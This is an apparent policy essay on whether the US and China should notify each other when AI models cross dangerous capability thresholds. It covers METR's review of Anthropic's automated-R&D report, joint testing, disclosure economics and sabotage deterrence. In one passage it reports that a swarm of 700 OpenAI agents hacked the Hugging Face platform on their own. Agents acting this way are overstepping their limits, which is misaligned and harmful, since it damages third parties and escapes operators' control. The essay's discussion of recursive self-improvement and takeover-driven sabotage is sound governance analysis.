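A threshold of two falls inside both ranges, so it is impossible to tell from the published numbers whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Simply applying that share to the extra 0.9 attributes 0.72 to AI, which means progress without the other causes would have been about 1.7 times the old rate. A government that wanted to avoid sending a notice could argue that AI alone had not doubled the rate of progress. A cautious one could reply that the threshold applies to overall progress and requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

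METR reviewed the August report itself in a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold and that the public report had understated the acceleration. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, mainly because of what it expected from future models. If METR's suspicion about July was right, almost four months passed between the crossing and the announcement, even though Anthropic had invited outside review.

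### What Beijing could have checked

A Chinese official reading METR's assessment in November could have recalculated the trend from the public benchmark scores of released Claude models, but this would not have settled whether progress had lastingly accelerated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone using only public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting acceleration look much more likely. The official could read those internal scores but could not confirm them or the dates on which staff began using each model.

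METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing some of what had been removed. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, Brinsa reports.

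Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, which takes evidence from inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that such evidence comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Mowshowitz backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full picture. A Chinese ministry has no such power, and it is the kind of reader from whom Anthropic wanted to keep the details.

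A crossing in hacking or pathogens would be easier to certify, because most of the evidence is the model's own performance on a task. An evaluator could run the tests itself and publish a score without revealing how the company trains its models. The Anthropic case also gives a foreign reader some reason to trust METR, which publicly contradicted a company it depends on for access, calling the situation more serious than the company had. But the company chose to let METR in, and a rival would need to know that the same would happen at a developer with something to hide.

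Any evaluator that collects several developers' secrets also becomes worth attacking. In August METR reported that intruders had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

### Tests that several countries have run together

Government institutes have some practice at joint testing, though not with China. In November 2024, the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, formed an international network of AI safety institutes. The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

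Its first joint exercise tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. In the second, in early 2025, the members gave two open models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages to see whether the models' safeguards held up. The safeguards varied by language, and automated graders sometimes disagreed with human ones. A third exercise examined AI agents that might leak data, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in what the models could do. None of the exercises measured how often two institutes working separately would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold.

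An American and British test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 comes closer. The two institutes tested the same model before its release and published a joint report, but each used its own hacking problems.

| Institute | Problems | o1 | Best earlier model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 40 public challenges | 45 per cent | 35 per cent |
| UK | Apprentice-level tasks, from a set of 47 public and private challenges | 36 per cent | 46 per cent |

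o1 scored ten points above its best predecessor in the American results and ten points below it in the British results. With so few problems, gaps of that size could be partly chance, and the two problem sets differed in content and difficulty. Neither institute did anything wrong, but under a treaty that depended on whether a new model was a better hacker than the old ones, two close allies who were cooperating fully would have reached opposite conclusions. Rivals would find it hard to believe that such a difference was innocent.

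A joint American and Chinese team could avoid this by agreeing on the problems first. Each side might write half of them and keep its half sealed until the day of the test. The host country's engineers would run the model on a machine in their own country while the visitors watched, and only the scores would leave the building. The visitors would not need a copy of the model, and the developer could not have prepared for the visitors' half of the problems. Each set could be used only once, because the host would have seen it.

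Argentina and Brazil have worked on a similar principle since 1991, when they set up a joint agency to account for nuclear material. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites, so neither has to trust the other's own experts. A model is harder to inspect than uranium, which can be weighed. A visiting team with a week could confirm that a model had crossed a threshold, but if the result was weaker, the team could say only that it had failed to elicit the capability. The agreement should ask for that narrower statement, such as "Two teams, with these tools and 50 million tokens per attempt, did not succeed." Both governments could sign that, and they could repeat the test when better tools appeared.

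With a standing international body, the two governments would not have to negotiate every visit. For nuclear material, IAEA inspectors have treaty rights to enter sites and check what states have declared. No organisation has such rights over AI models, and American companies that redact their data from a friendly evaluator's report would presumably resist granting these rights to an organisation with Chinese staff. The body would also need specialists whom developers already pay very well. For the next few years, national officials will probably have to decide for themselves when to send a notice, and an international agreement can at most help them decide consistently.

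### How health officials decide what to report

States already assess disease outbreaks on their own territory under the International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind almost every country. A state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency. Officials make that judgment using a flow chart in an annex to the regulations, called the decision instrument.

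A few diseases skip the questions. A single case of smallpox, of polio from wild virus, of SARS or of a new subtype of human influenza always requires a notice. For a second list, which includes cholera, Ebola and yellow fever, and for anything else that might matter internationally, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
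4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers are enough to require a notice. The instrument doesn't require laboratory proof, so officials can use it before they know what they are dealing with.

In 2009, Thomas Haustein and colleagues tested how consistently officials apply it. They described ten invented events to the notification offices of 193 countries, and 142 replied. A panel of experts judged the same events. A median of 82 per cent of the offices agreed with the panel on the five events it considered notifiable, but a median of only 51 per cent agreed on the other five, so about half the offices would have sent a notice that the experts thought unnecessary. The researchers published their results in the WHO's *Bulletin* in 2011 and recommended clearer definitions and more guidance.

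Applied to AI, those rates would produce many false alarms. Suppose governments assess 100 models, of which ten deserve a notice. They would report about eight of the ten (0.82 × 10) and about 44 of the other 90 (0.49 × 90), so only about one notice in six would be justified. Real events might be easier or harder to judge than the invented ones. The officials in the study had nothing at stake, whereas a country that reports an outbreak may face travel and trade bans. The study therefore measured honest disagreement but not the temptation to answer "no".

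The format would still suit a capability agreement better than a single score would. The list of events that always require a notice could contain a few clear results, such as a model completing an agreed simulated attack on a company network without help. For everything else, officials could ask whether the possible harm is very large, whether the model is far more capable than any that the public can download, whether outsiders might obtain it, and whether the developer's own tests have failed to rule out a crossing. The pathogen model would probably get a "yes" on at least the first and last questions, and Washington would have to report it even though nobody had proved that it could help build a weapon.

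The regulations also cover cases where a state stays silent. The WHO may act on reports from other sources, including journalists and doctors, and ask the country concerned to verify them. The country must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. A similar rule for AI would give private evaluators and foreign institutes a role without making their findings binding. Under such a rule, Beijing could have asked Washington on November 5 about METR's published doubts about Anthropic's July models, and Washington would have had to reply by the next day, four days before Anthropic's own announcement.

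## Would a duty to notify discourage testing?

Washington could answer such an inquiry promptly and truthfully by saying that nobody had tested the model. If an agreement covers only crossings that somebody knows about, a developer that never tests its model has nothing to report to its government, which then has nothing to report to its rival. The company in the pathogen example had a finding to report only because it had paid biologists to look for one.

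### Sellers who have to disclose

Economists usually study this problem by modeling a seller who can test a product before offering it to buyers. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that the seller will always test and disclose if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if it is compulsory. This result, which they called paradoxical, follows from how buyers interpret silence. Testing is free in their model, so when disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested the product and got a bad result. When disclosure is compulsory, buyers conclude that a law-abiding seller who publishes nothing has not tested, so they treat the product as average.

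Frontier models are expensive to test. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assume that each firm must pay to learn how much harm its product does. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes a good result and withholds a bad one. Buyers are only somewhat suspicious of silence, since some silent firms haven't tested. If disclosure is compulsory, a firm with a bad result must reveal it and loses customers, while buyers no longer suspect an untested firm of hiding one. Both effects make testing less valuable to the firm, so fewer firms pay for it.

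Suppose, for illustration, that a product is equally likely to do its buyer no harm or 8 units of harm, and that the firm's profit is (10 − h)² ÷ 4, where h is the harm buyers expect.

| Rule | Profit after testing | Profit without testing | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure | 25 or 1, average 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Voluntary disclosure, if 40 per cent of firms test | 25 or 6.25, average 15.6 | 6.25 | 9.4 |

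Under the voluntary rule, buyers expect 5 units of harm from a silent firm, because some silent firms have not tested and others are hiding bad results. A firm whose test costs 7 would test under that rule but not if disclosure were compulsory. But the public learns more from each test under a compulsory rule, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society.

Their result depends on the state being unable to control how much firms test. If it could, they write, compulsory disclosure would plainly be the better rule. They also assume that buyers cannot tell a firm with a bad result from one with no result, but that the state sometimes can, because it can compel testimony and issue subpoenas. Beijing cannot subpoena an American laboratory, so under a treaty it might still suspect any developer that reported nothing of hiding a bad result. A developer that had not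 tested would then benefit less from compulsory disclosure than a firm in the model does.

Less testing is not always a loss, but the economic argument for this does not fit AI developers well. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that people investigate too much when disclosure is voluntary, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that this result assumes a seller who starts out knowing no more than the buyer and has all the bargaining power. But an AI developer usually knows more about its model than any outsider, and no foreign health ministry will pay it for a warning that helps the ministry prepare.

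Bar-Gill and Porat give the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under her foundations. If she must show buyers any survey she commissions, she may do better not to commission one and let buyers assume her house is average. A developer that already suspects its model can help with pathogens is in much the same position.

### What a test is worth to a developer

Let p be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, B the developer's gain from knowing about a crossing, N the cost to it of the notification and c the cost of the test. The gain might come from fixing the model's safeguards before an attack. The cost of notification includes lost business abroad and whatever a foreign government does with the information. With p = 0.2, B = 30, N = 50 and c = 1, the test is worth

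pB − c = 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5 without a duty to notify, and

p(B − N) − c = 0.2 × (30 − 50) − 1 = −5 with one.

The duty makes the developer prefer to skip a test that would otherwise be worth running. An expected penalty of more than 5 for not testing would restore the incentive to test. If inspectors catch only one skipped test in ten, the fine has to exceed 50.

The deterrent is strongest where a test matters most.

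| Chance that the model has crossed | Value of the test without the duty | Value with the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.5 | −2 |
| 20 per cent | 5 | −5 |
| 60 per cent | 17 | −13 |

A duty to notify would give developers the most reason to avoid testing when they suspect their model has crossed the threshold, which is when they would otherwise have the most reason to test.

These results depend on the invented numbers, and two changes would reverse them. In this model, a clean result earns the developer nothing, whereas the firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model test partly because good results attract customers. If hospitals or governments preferred models with a clean result, and their preference were worth more than 6.25 to the developer, the developer would gain from testing even with the duty.

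The model also assumes that an unnoticed crossing stays unnoticed. Suppose instead that it comes to light anyway with probability q, through a user or an outside tester, and that the developer then bears the cost of notification after all. Compared with not testing, the test is now worth

p(B − (1 − q)N) − c = −5 + 10q

so it pays once q is above one half. Hacking ability probably comes to light more often than help with pathogens, because so many outsiders try models on real software.

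### A government that would rather not know

The same reasoning applies to the government that would have to send the notice. Suppose it can learn about a crossing just by asking the company. Knowing about a crossing is worth 60 to the government because it can prepare its hospitals, but telling its rival harms it by 100. With a 20 per cent chance of a crossing, asking is worth 12 without a treaty and −8 with one.

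A duty to notify could discourage testing in the United States, where testing under the June 2026 order is voluntary and focuses on cyberattacks. Having to tell Beijing about dangerous results would give officials a reason to leave the order as it is, though nothing suggests that they designed it to avoid such results.

A government has its own strong reasons to know what its companies can build, so it seems unlikely to remain completely ignorant. It might instead keep the knowledge in an intelligence agency or a classified programme and argue that the office responsible for notices never received it. A treaty could prevent this by treating anything a company or agency knows as known to the state. The government would then gain nothing by not asking what a company knows, though the company could still avoid testing.

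Voluntary notification would have the same effect on testing as a duty to notify if each government also had a right to question the other, like the WHO's right to seek verification of an outbreak. Bar-Gill and Porat observe that a voluntary disclosure rule becomes compulsory once buyers can ask a direct question and the law requires a truthful reply.

### Chemicals that nobody tested

The United States has had a similar rule for industrial chemicals since the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. A company that obtains information suggesting that its chemical poses a substantial risk must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), currently within 30 days. The act did not require companies to look for such information. Stephenson (2009), in *Chemical Regulation*, testified for Congress's audit office that about 700 new chemicals came into use each year, and that 85 per cent of the notices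 companies filed about them contained no health or safety test data. Tests could take over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and he said companies had no incentive to run them.

The EPA could issue a rule requiring tests of a chemical already on the market, but it first had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made it in large quantities and exposure was substantial. Each rule took two to ten years to complete. By 2009 the agency had required tests of only about 200 of the roughly 80,000 chemicals in use. In 2016 Congress gave it the power to order tests more directly.

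Lin (2010), in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, cites a 1998 EPA study of about 3,000 chemicals that American companies made or imported in the largest volumes. The public could find a full set of basic toxicity data for 7 per cent of them and no such data for nearly half. Lin regards the lack of testing as a rational response to the market and the law. Companies can seldom profit from toxicity data, and not testing protects them from lawsuits because people who fall ill need such data to prove in court what harmed them.

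*Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004) gives an example similar to the homeowner's. American law can make the owner of contaminated land pay to clean it up, so owners who suspect heavy contamination may keep the land and avoid investigating, hoping nobody discovers the problem.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the duty to report. Toxicity tests were expensive and unprofitable, so companies might have run just as few without the duty. Many companies kept testing. EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* counts 25,222 initial reports under the duty between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, or more than 500 a year. The agency now expects about 552 a year from only 35 companies. Nearly all reports come from large and medium-sized firms, which can afford the tests. Leading AI developers are more like those firms than like small chemical makers,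 so the American record suggests that a duty to notify would reduce their testing without ending it.

The act penalizes companies for withholding information they have, so a company that had never studied its chemicals would have nothing to withhold. EPA (2005) announced that DuPont would pay $10.25 million in a case about PFOA, a synthetic chemical, and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The fine was then the agency's largest civil administrative penalty under any federal environmental law. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reported that DuPont later paid $3.3 million to settle a case over its failure to report possible health risks.

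### Countries that reported outbreaks

States that report a disease outbreak know that others may close their borders in response. Peru reported cholera in 1991 and lost an estimated $770 million in trade and tourism. Common estimates put India's losses after a 1994 plague outbreak at nearly $2 billion. The risk of such restrictions is one of the criteria in the WHO's decision instrument, so officials sometimes have to send a notice partly because they expect it to hurt their country.

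On November 24, 2021, South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant to the WHO, which named it Omicron two days later. By then Britain had suspended flights from six southern African countries, and on November 29 the United States began barring most travellers from eight countries in the region. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch scientists soon found the variant in samples taken as early as November 19, before South Africa reported it. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, when Omicron was already spreading widely in both countries.

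A country with few sequencing laboratories would probably have escaped the bans, at least for a while. Yet South African scientists kept sequencing, and the following spring they helped identify two more variants, BA.4 and BA.5. South African doctors and health officials needed the results, so B was high in the model. The case is rather weak evidence that the harm from reporting stops people from testing, though it is good evidence that reporting can cause harm.

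The International Health Regulations are supposed to limit such costs by requiring states not to restrict travel and trade more than necessary. A state that goes beyond the WHO's advice and significantly disrupts traffic must explain its reasons within 48 hours. Dozens of countries still restricted travel from southern Africa, although the WHO had advised against blanket bans. A similar promise in an AI agreement would offer little protection unless breaking it had consequences.

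### What developers have done so far

There is little direct evidence from AI, mainly because no government has yet had to notify a rival of a capability. The closest domestic precedent is President Biden's 2023 executive order. Until official testing guidance existed, it required developers of the largest models to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons and hacking, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The order lasted about fifteen months, and there is no good evidence on whether developers tested less because of it.

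O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, found several disincentives to report dangerous capabilities to the US government. Many of the experts they interviewed complained, unprompted, that the definitions were too vague. These experts warned that vague definitions might lead companies to report too much, to avoid liability for staying silent, or too little, if they feared that a report would fall outside legal protections. The findings concern how companies handle results they already have, and provide little evidence on whether companies would avoid running tests.

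Developers already cut testing for other reasons. In April 2025, people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that staff and outside groups had been getting days to evaluate new models, compared with months for earlier ones, and blamed competition. The report did not show that OpenAI was trying to avoid a finding, but a company under competitive pressure would have one more reason to keep a test short if a bad result meant notifying the Chinese government.

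Developers also have good reasons to test. A hacking test measures how well a model finds flaws in software, a skill customers will pay for. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models, and SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments. Companies need to know what a thief could do with a model's weights. They also know that outsiders may find a dangerous capability first, as XBOW's engineers did when they found more hacking ability in GPT-5 than OpenAI's own tests had.

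These reasons are weakest for biological weapons. A trial of whether novices can grow a pathogen with a model's help is slow and expensive, and few customers would buy a model because it did well. Anthropic and OpenAI have run biological tests anyway and published awkward results, but no foreign government was entitled to a notice at the time. If a treaty did reduce testing, it would probably reduce biological testing first, and those are the tests outsiders are least likely to replace.

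### Ways to make ignorance less attractive

In the model, negotiators could restore the incentive to test in several ways.

| Change | What makes the test worthwhile |
|---|---|
| A fine for skipping the test, with a one-in-ten chance of being caught | A fine above 50 |
| A fine for a crossing the developer should have known about, if one in ten comes to light | A fine above 200 |
| A cheaper notification | A cost below 25 instead of 50 |
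| A greater gain from knowing | A gain above 55 instead of 30 |

Compulsory tests are the most direct remedy, and Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning supports them. But a rule can require only the tests its drafters thought to include. Polinsky and Shavell note that US regulations require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke.

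A developer could also comply with a test rule by testing badly. Suppose a crude test costs 0.2 and finds only one crossing in five. With the duty to notify, it costs the developer

0.2 × 0.2 × (50 − 30) + 0.2 = 1

while the careful test costs it 5. A treaty would therefore have to set a minimum effort, such as the number of tokens and the tools a model gets, and raise it as methods improve.

Under a "should have known" standard, a developer is responsible for a crossing that a competent tester would have found. The developer can choose its own testing methods, but it is fined only if the crossing comes to light, which is why the fine in the table is so large. Experts also disagree about what counts as competent testing. A court would have to decide whether a developer could have foreseen scaffolding that someone invented seven months later. Two rival governments have no court they would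 both trust to decide this, so each would have to apply the standard to its own companies.

Larger penalties for withholding information also do not necessarily lead to more disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modelled a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller disclosed less often as the damages or the chance of being caught rose. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. The result may not carry over to a treaty, because governments would not be buying anything from each other.

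A developer would gain more from knowing its model's dangers if it had to pay for any harm the model caused, whether or not it knew of the danger. Polinsky and Shavell find that under this rule, called strict liability, compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect, because buyers know they will be compensated. Strict liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay for a pandemic and most of the victims might live in countries whose courts have no jurisdiction over the company.

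Legal protection for prompt reports makes notifying less risky. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. American aviation separates the two. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA programme within ten days usually escape a penalty from the aviation regulator. The EPA tried something similar in 1991, when it invited chemical companies to audit their files and hand over studies they should have reported. By 1996 it had settled with 123 of them.

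An AI law could likewise protect a developer from fines if it reported a crossing within, say, three days of finding it. The protection should not cover a company that had ignored earlier warnings, because otherwise it would excuse carelessness. It also would not prevent a foreign government from acting against the developer, so immunity from American fines would do little to reassure a company that mainly fears Beijing will ban its model or try to steal it.

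Governments could lower those costs by limiting what a notice says and who reads it, but too much secrecy makes a notice useless. Stephenson found that companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95 per cent of their notices on new chemicals, and state officials complained that they could not use this information to plan for emergencies. Governments could also delay the foreign notice. Bar-Gill and Porat propose requiring a seller to disclose a bad result only after the sale, which they find preserves more of the incentive to investigate than immediate disclosure does. Similarly, a developer could report to its own government at once, with the notice to the rival delayed until the company had secured the model. The rival would lose some warning time, but it would be more likely that somebody had run the test.

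Outside testers make the decision to test less dependent on the developer. A government institute or a private evaluator that chooses its own tests has no product to protect, and anyone can test a public model. In the United States and Britain, however, outsiders still need the developer's permission to test unreleased models, and a company worried about triggering a notice could refuse. A treaty could oblige each government to require access, but the institute would then be working for a government that might also prefer not to know whether a model had crossed the threshold.

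More openness about testing may not help both sides. Herresthal, an economist at the University of Bonn, used a model to compare tests that a decision maker can observe with hidden tests whose results the tester may withhold. When the two disagreed strongly about how safe a product should be, both did better with hidden testing. When they disagreed less, hidden testing helped the tester but hurt the decision maker. Herresthal assumes that the two would agree on what to do if they knew all the facts, which may not be true of Washington and Beijing. Still, the results suggest letting developers run exploratory tests in private and applying the duty to notify only to an agreed final test.

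Negotiators could also require a government to send a notice whenever a crossing has not been ruled out, which would include every untested model. The EU's chemicals law, which took effect in 2007, similarly bars companies from selling substances they make or import above set volumes unless they supply data on them. Under such a notification rule, the developer in the model would face a cost of 50 for not testing and 5 for testing, so it would test. But even careful testers often cannot rule out a crossing, so many honest developers would pay for the test and still have to report. The rule would also cover thousands of small models that no one has any reason to test, unless the parties agreed on another way to exclude them.

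## What does a state gain and lose by telling a rival?

A notice directly benefits the country that receives it. The sender gives away information immediately and benefits later, if at all, so a government may have a reason to avoid learning that a model has crossed the threshold.

### What the sender gets back

If the United States warned China about a model that can break into networks, Chinese officials could fix hospital and bank software before anyone misused the model. The United States would benefit too, because the damage from an attack might spread beyond China. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It spread through company networks and cost firms around the world, including the American drug maker Merck, an estimated $10 billion. A pathogen made with a model's help would spread across borders at least as easily.

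Analysts told ABC News that criminals and terrorists threaten both countries (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Before the September talks, the United States suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Notices would help prevent these attacks, because a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to search its records for a kind of attack it thinks no model can carry out.

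A notice might also keep a rival from mistaking an accident for an attack. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes how a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the Hugging Face platform on its own in July 2026. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have had to work out quickly whether somebody had ordered it. Officials who already knew that an American model could do this unaided would find an accident easier to believe, but also a deliberate attack, so the notice would be most useful if an incident alert followed promptly. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a channel requires only that both sides recognise shared vulnerabilities, not that they trust each other. Earlier hotlines have a poor record, however. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts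 after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

The sender can also hope to receive notices in return, but this benefits the leading country less because its rival has fewer crossings to report. Suppose a government loses 4 units by sending a notice and gains 6 by receiving one, and American models cross four thresholds in a year while Chinese models cross one. The United States would lose 16 units and gain 6, so it would come out ahead only if China's better preparation brought it more than 2.5 units of benefit per notice sent. China would lose 4 and gain 24, so it would find the agreement attractive even without any such benefit.

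### What a notice gives away

On July 24, 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but didn't say it was atomic. Stalin's spies had already told him about the project, and according to Marshal Zhukov's memoirs, he decided that day to speed up the Soviet one. Two weeks later, the bombing of Hiroshima showed the world the weapon worked. The US government then published the Smyth Report, which described much of the physics and the production methods but left out the bomb's design. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Its spies had supplied so much detail that nobody can say how much the official disclosures helped.

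AI companies have had a similar experience. OpenAI released the first version of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, along with its weights and a description of its training. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, but knowing that the approach worked probably helped DeepSeek as well.

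A state that notifies a rival gives up only the information the rival would not have learned anyway. Once a company has announced a model and published its test scores, a government that repeats them to a rival reveals almost nothing. A notice reveals the most when a company keeps the model for its own use, which is also when the rival has no other warning.

If the notice names the developer, spies also learn whose computers hold something worth stealing. Lim and Kok report that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, an accusation Beijing called groundless. Some Americans also see intelligence value in US-China talks on AI. Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat in China, said the talks let Washington see Chinese successes and failures. Without them, she thought, the United States would lose the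 ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can read such remarks and have reason to suspect that American visitors come to gather intelligence.

### When states reveal secret weapons

Some military capabilities lose their value once an adversary understands them. Unlike a tank, a way into an enemy's software may stop working once the enemy has heard of it. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that revealing such capabilities can benefit a state in a long peacetime competition, where it has time to turn an impressive demonstration into lasting political gains, contrary to the usual view that states have few reasons to reveal them. Long set out the choice in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military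 Capabilities* (2021), a podcast by International Security, the journal that published the study.

| | The rival can fix its weakness quickly | The fix would take the rival years |
|---|---|---|
| The state has nothing else that does the job | Conceal | Mixed |
| The state has other ways to do it | Mixed | Reveal |

Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States had few other ways to get early warning of a major war and thought the Soviets could counter the tracking fairly easily, so it kept its success secret. A spy ring in the US Navy told Moscow anyway. The Soviet navy responded with longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay close to home. By the 1980s the Americans had regained much of their ability to track the submarines and talked about it openly, because they believed the Soviets would struggle to build quieter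 ones even if they knew about the tracking.

By this reasoning, a government should be most reluctant to reveal individual software flaws, which a rival can patch in days. It loses much less by admitting that a model is good at finding flaws. A rival such as China can't use that news to patch every program it runs, and other developers tend to match the ability within months. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's study in *Article Review 145*, makes the general point that a state can show it is able to do something while withholding the technical data that explain how.

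The trade-off should hardly arise for biological weapons. The United States and China have both renounced them under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, so neither can openly claim a military use for a model that helps people make pathogens. A state that notifies a rival about such a model may still reveal how advanced the developer is, but it does not give up a weapon it was planning to use.

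### How much can a state safely show?

A government that receives no notices will want to check that its rival has nothing to report. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why such checks are hard to arrange. They model a state that might secretly build a weapon and another that monitors it. The first state keeps its promise not to build if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

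Here k is the cost of the secret effort, λ is the chance that it succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes it. G is what the state gains from a new weapon compared with being punished, S is what the deal saves the two countries together, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left-hand side is the most the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

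With δ = 0.95, λ = 0.2, S = 2, G = 8 and k = 0.5, monitoring must have at least a 42 per cent chance of exposing the effort. For a more decisive weapon, with G = 12, the minimum rises to 92 per cent. But inspectors also learn other things, and at some point their government would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the deal. If that point comes when the chance of exposure reaches 60 per cent, the two countries can agree about the less decisive weapon but not about the more decisive one.

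Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit the construction of large warships because each could count the others' ships without being given access.

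Inspecting an AI model would be much more like inspecting an Iraqi laboratory than a battleship, because inspectors looking for an unreported crossing would need access to a company's best unreleased models, which are kept alongside its training methods and customers' data. Coe and Vaynman add that even voluntary reports can let a rival infer things the sender meant to keep secret. For example, three notices dated March, July and September would let Beijing estimate how fast American developers were progressing, even if the notices gave no details. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report were meant to protect this general kind of information.

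A notification agreement needs less monitoring than a ban because states keep the capability, so a state that breaks the agreement gains only the benefit of secrecy. By Coe and Vaynman's logic, this smaller gain means that an agreement with fairly light monitoring might last for pathogens, even if one for automated AI research would not.

### Whether a notice invites sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that if a state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals will disable the project. They could begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and finally attack data centres physically. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

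The event most likely to provoke this is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and each generation builds the next. Telling Beijing about progress in automated AI research could therefore be dangerous in a way that telling it about pathogens is not. The threshold Anthropic declared met in November 2026 falls well short of full automation, but a worried reader in Beijing might not rely on that difference.

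Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond to critics at the think tank RAND, who fear that a state with poor intelligence about its rival might attack too early. They accept the danger but blame it on the race itself, and they want more transparency and regular discussion of what would provoke sabotage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more sceptical of deterrence by sabotage, which they think stays stable only while countries can see each other's projects well. Both positions support sending notices. An honest message that an American laboratory was not weeks from full automation could ease tensions if Beijing had feared that it was, but the same message would alarm Beijing if it had thought the Americans were a year behind. Washington would have to guess what Beijing believed before sending it.

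Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that major powers would pause when a test showed a hazardous capability, because armed forces want those capabilities. A notice probably won't persuade a rival to hold back.

### Why Beijing might not believe it

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) argues that an adversary is unlikely to believe a claim about a secret capability without proof, and that proof can show the adversary how to counter it. The paper illustrates the disbelief with a scene from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general hears about a secret Soviet doomsday machine and dismisses it as "an obvious commie trick".

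States have given each other good reason to distrust what a rival discloses. Green and Long describe how American officials in the 1980s let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false details about how they worked. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a state may reveal a capability to make its competitors spend money on defences against something they only half understand. A Chinese analyst who received a vague warning about American hacking models would have to consider whether it was meant to send Chinese engineers on a long and expensive search.

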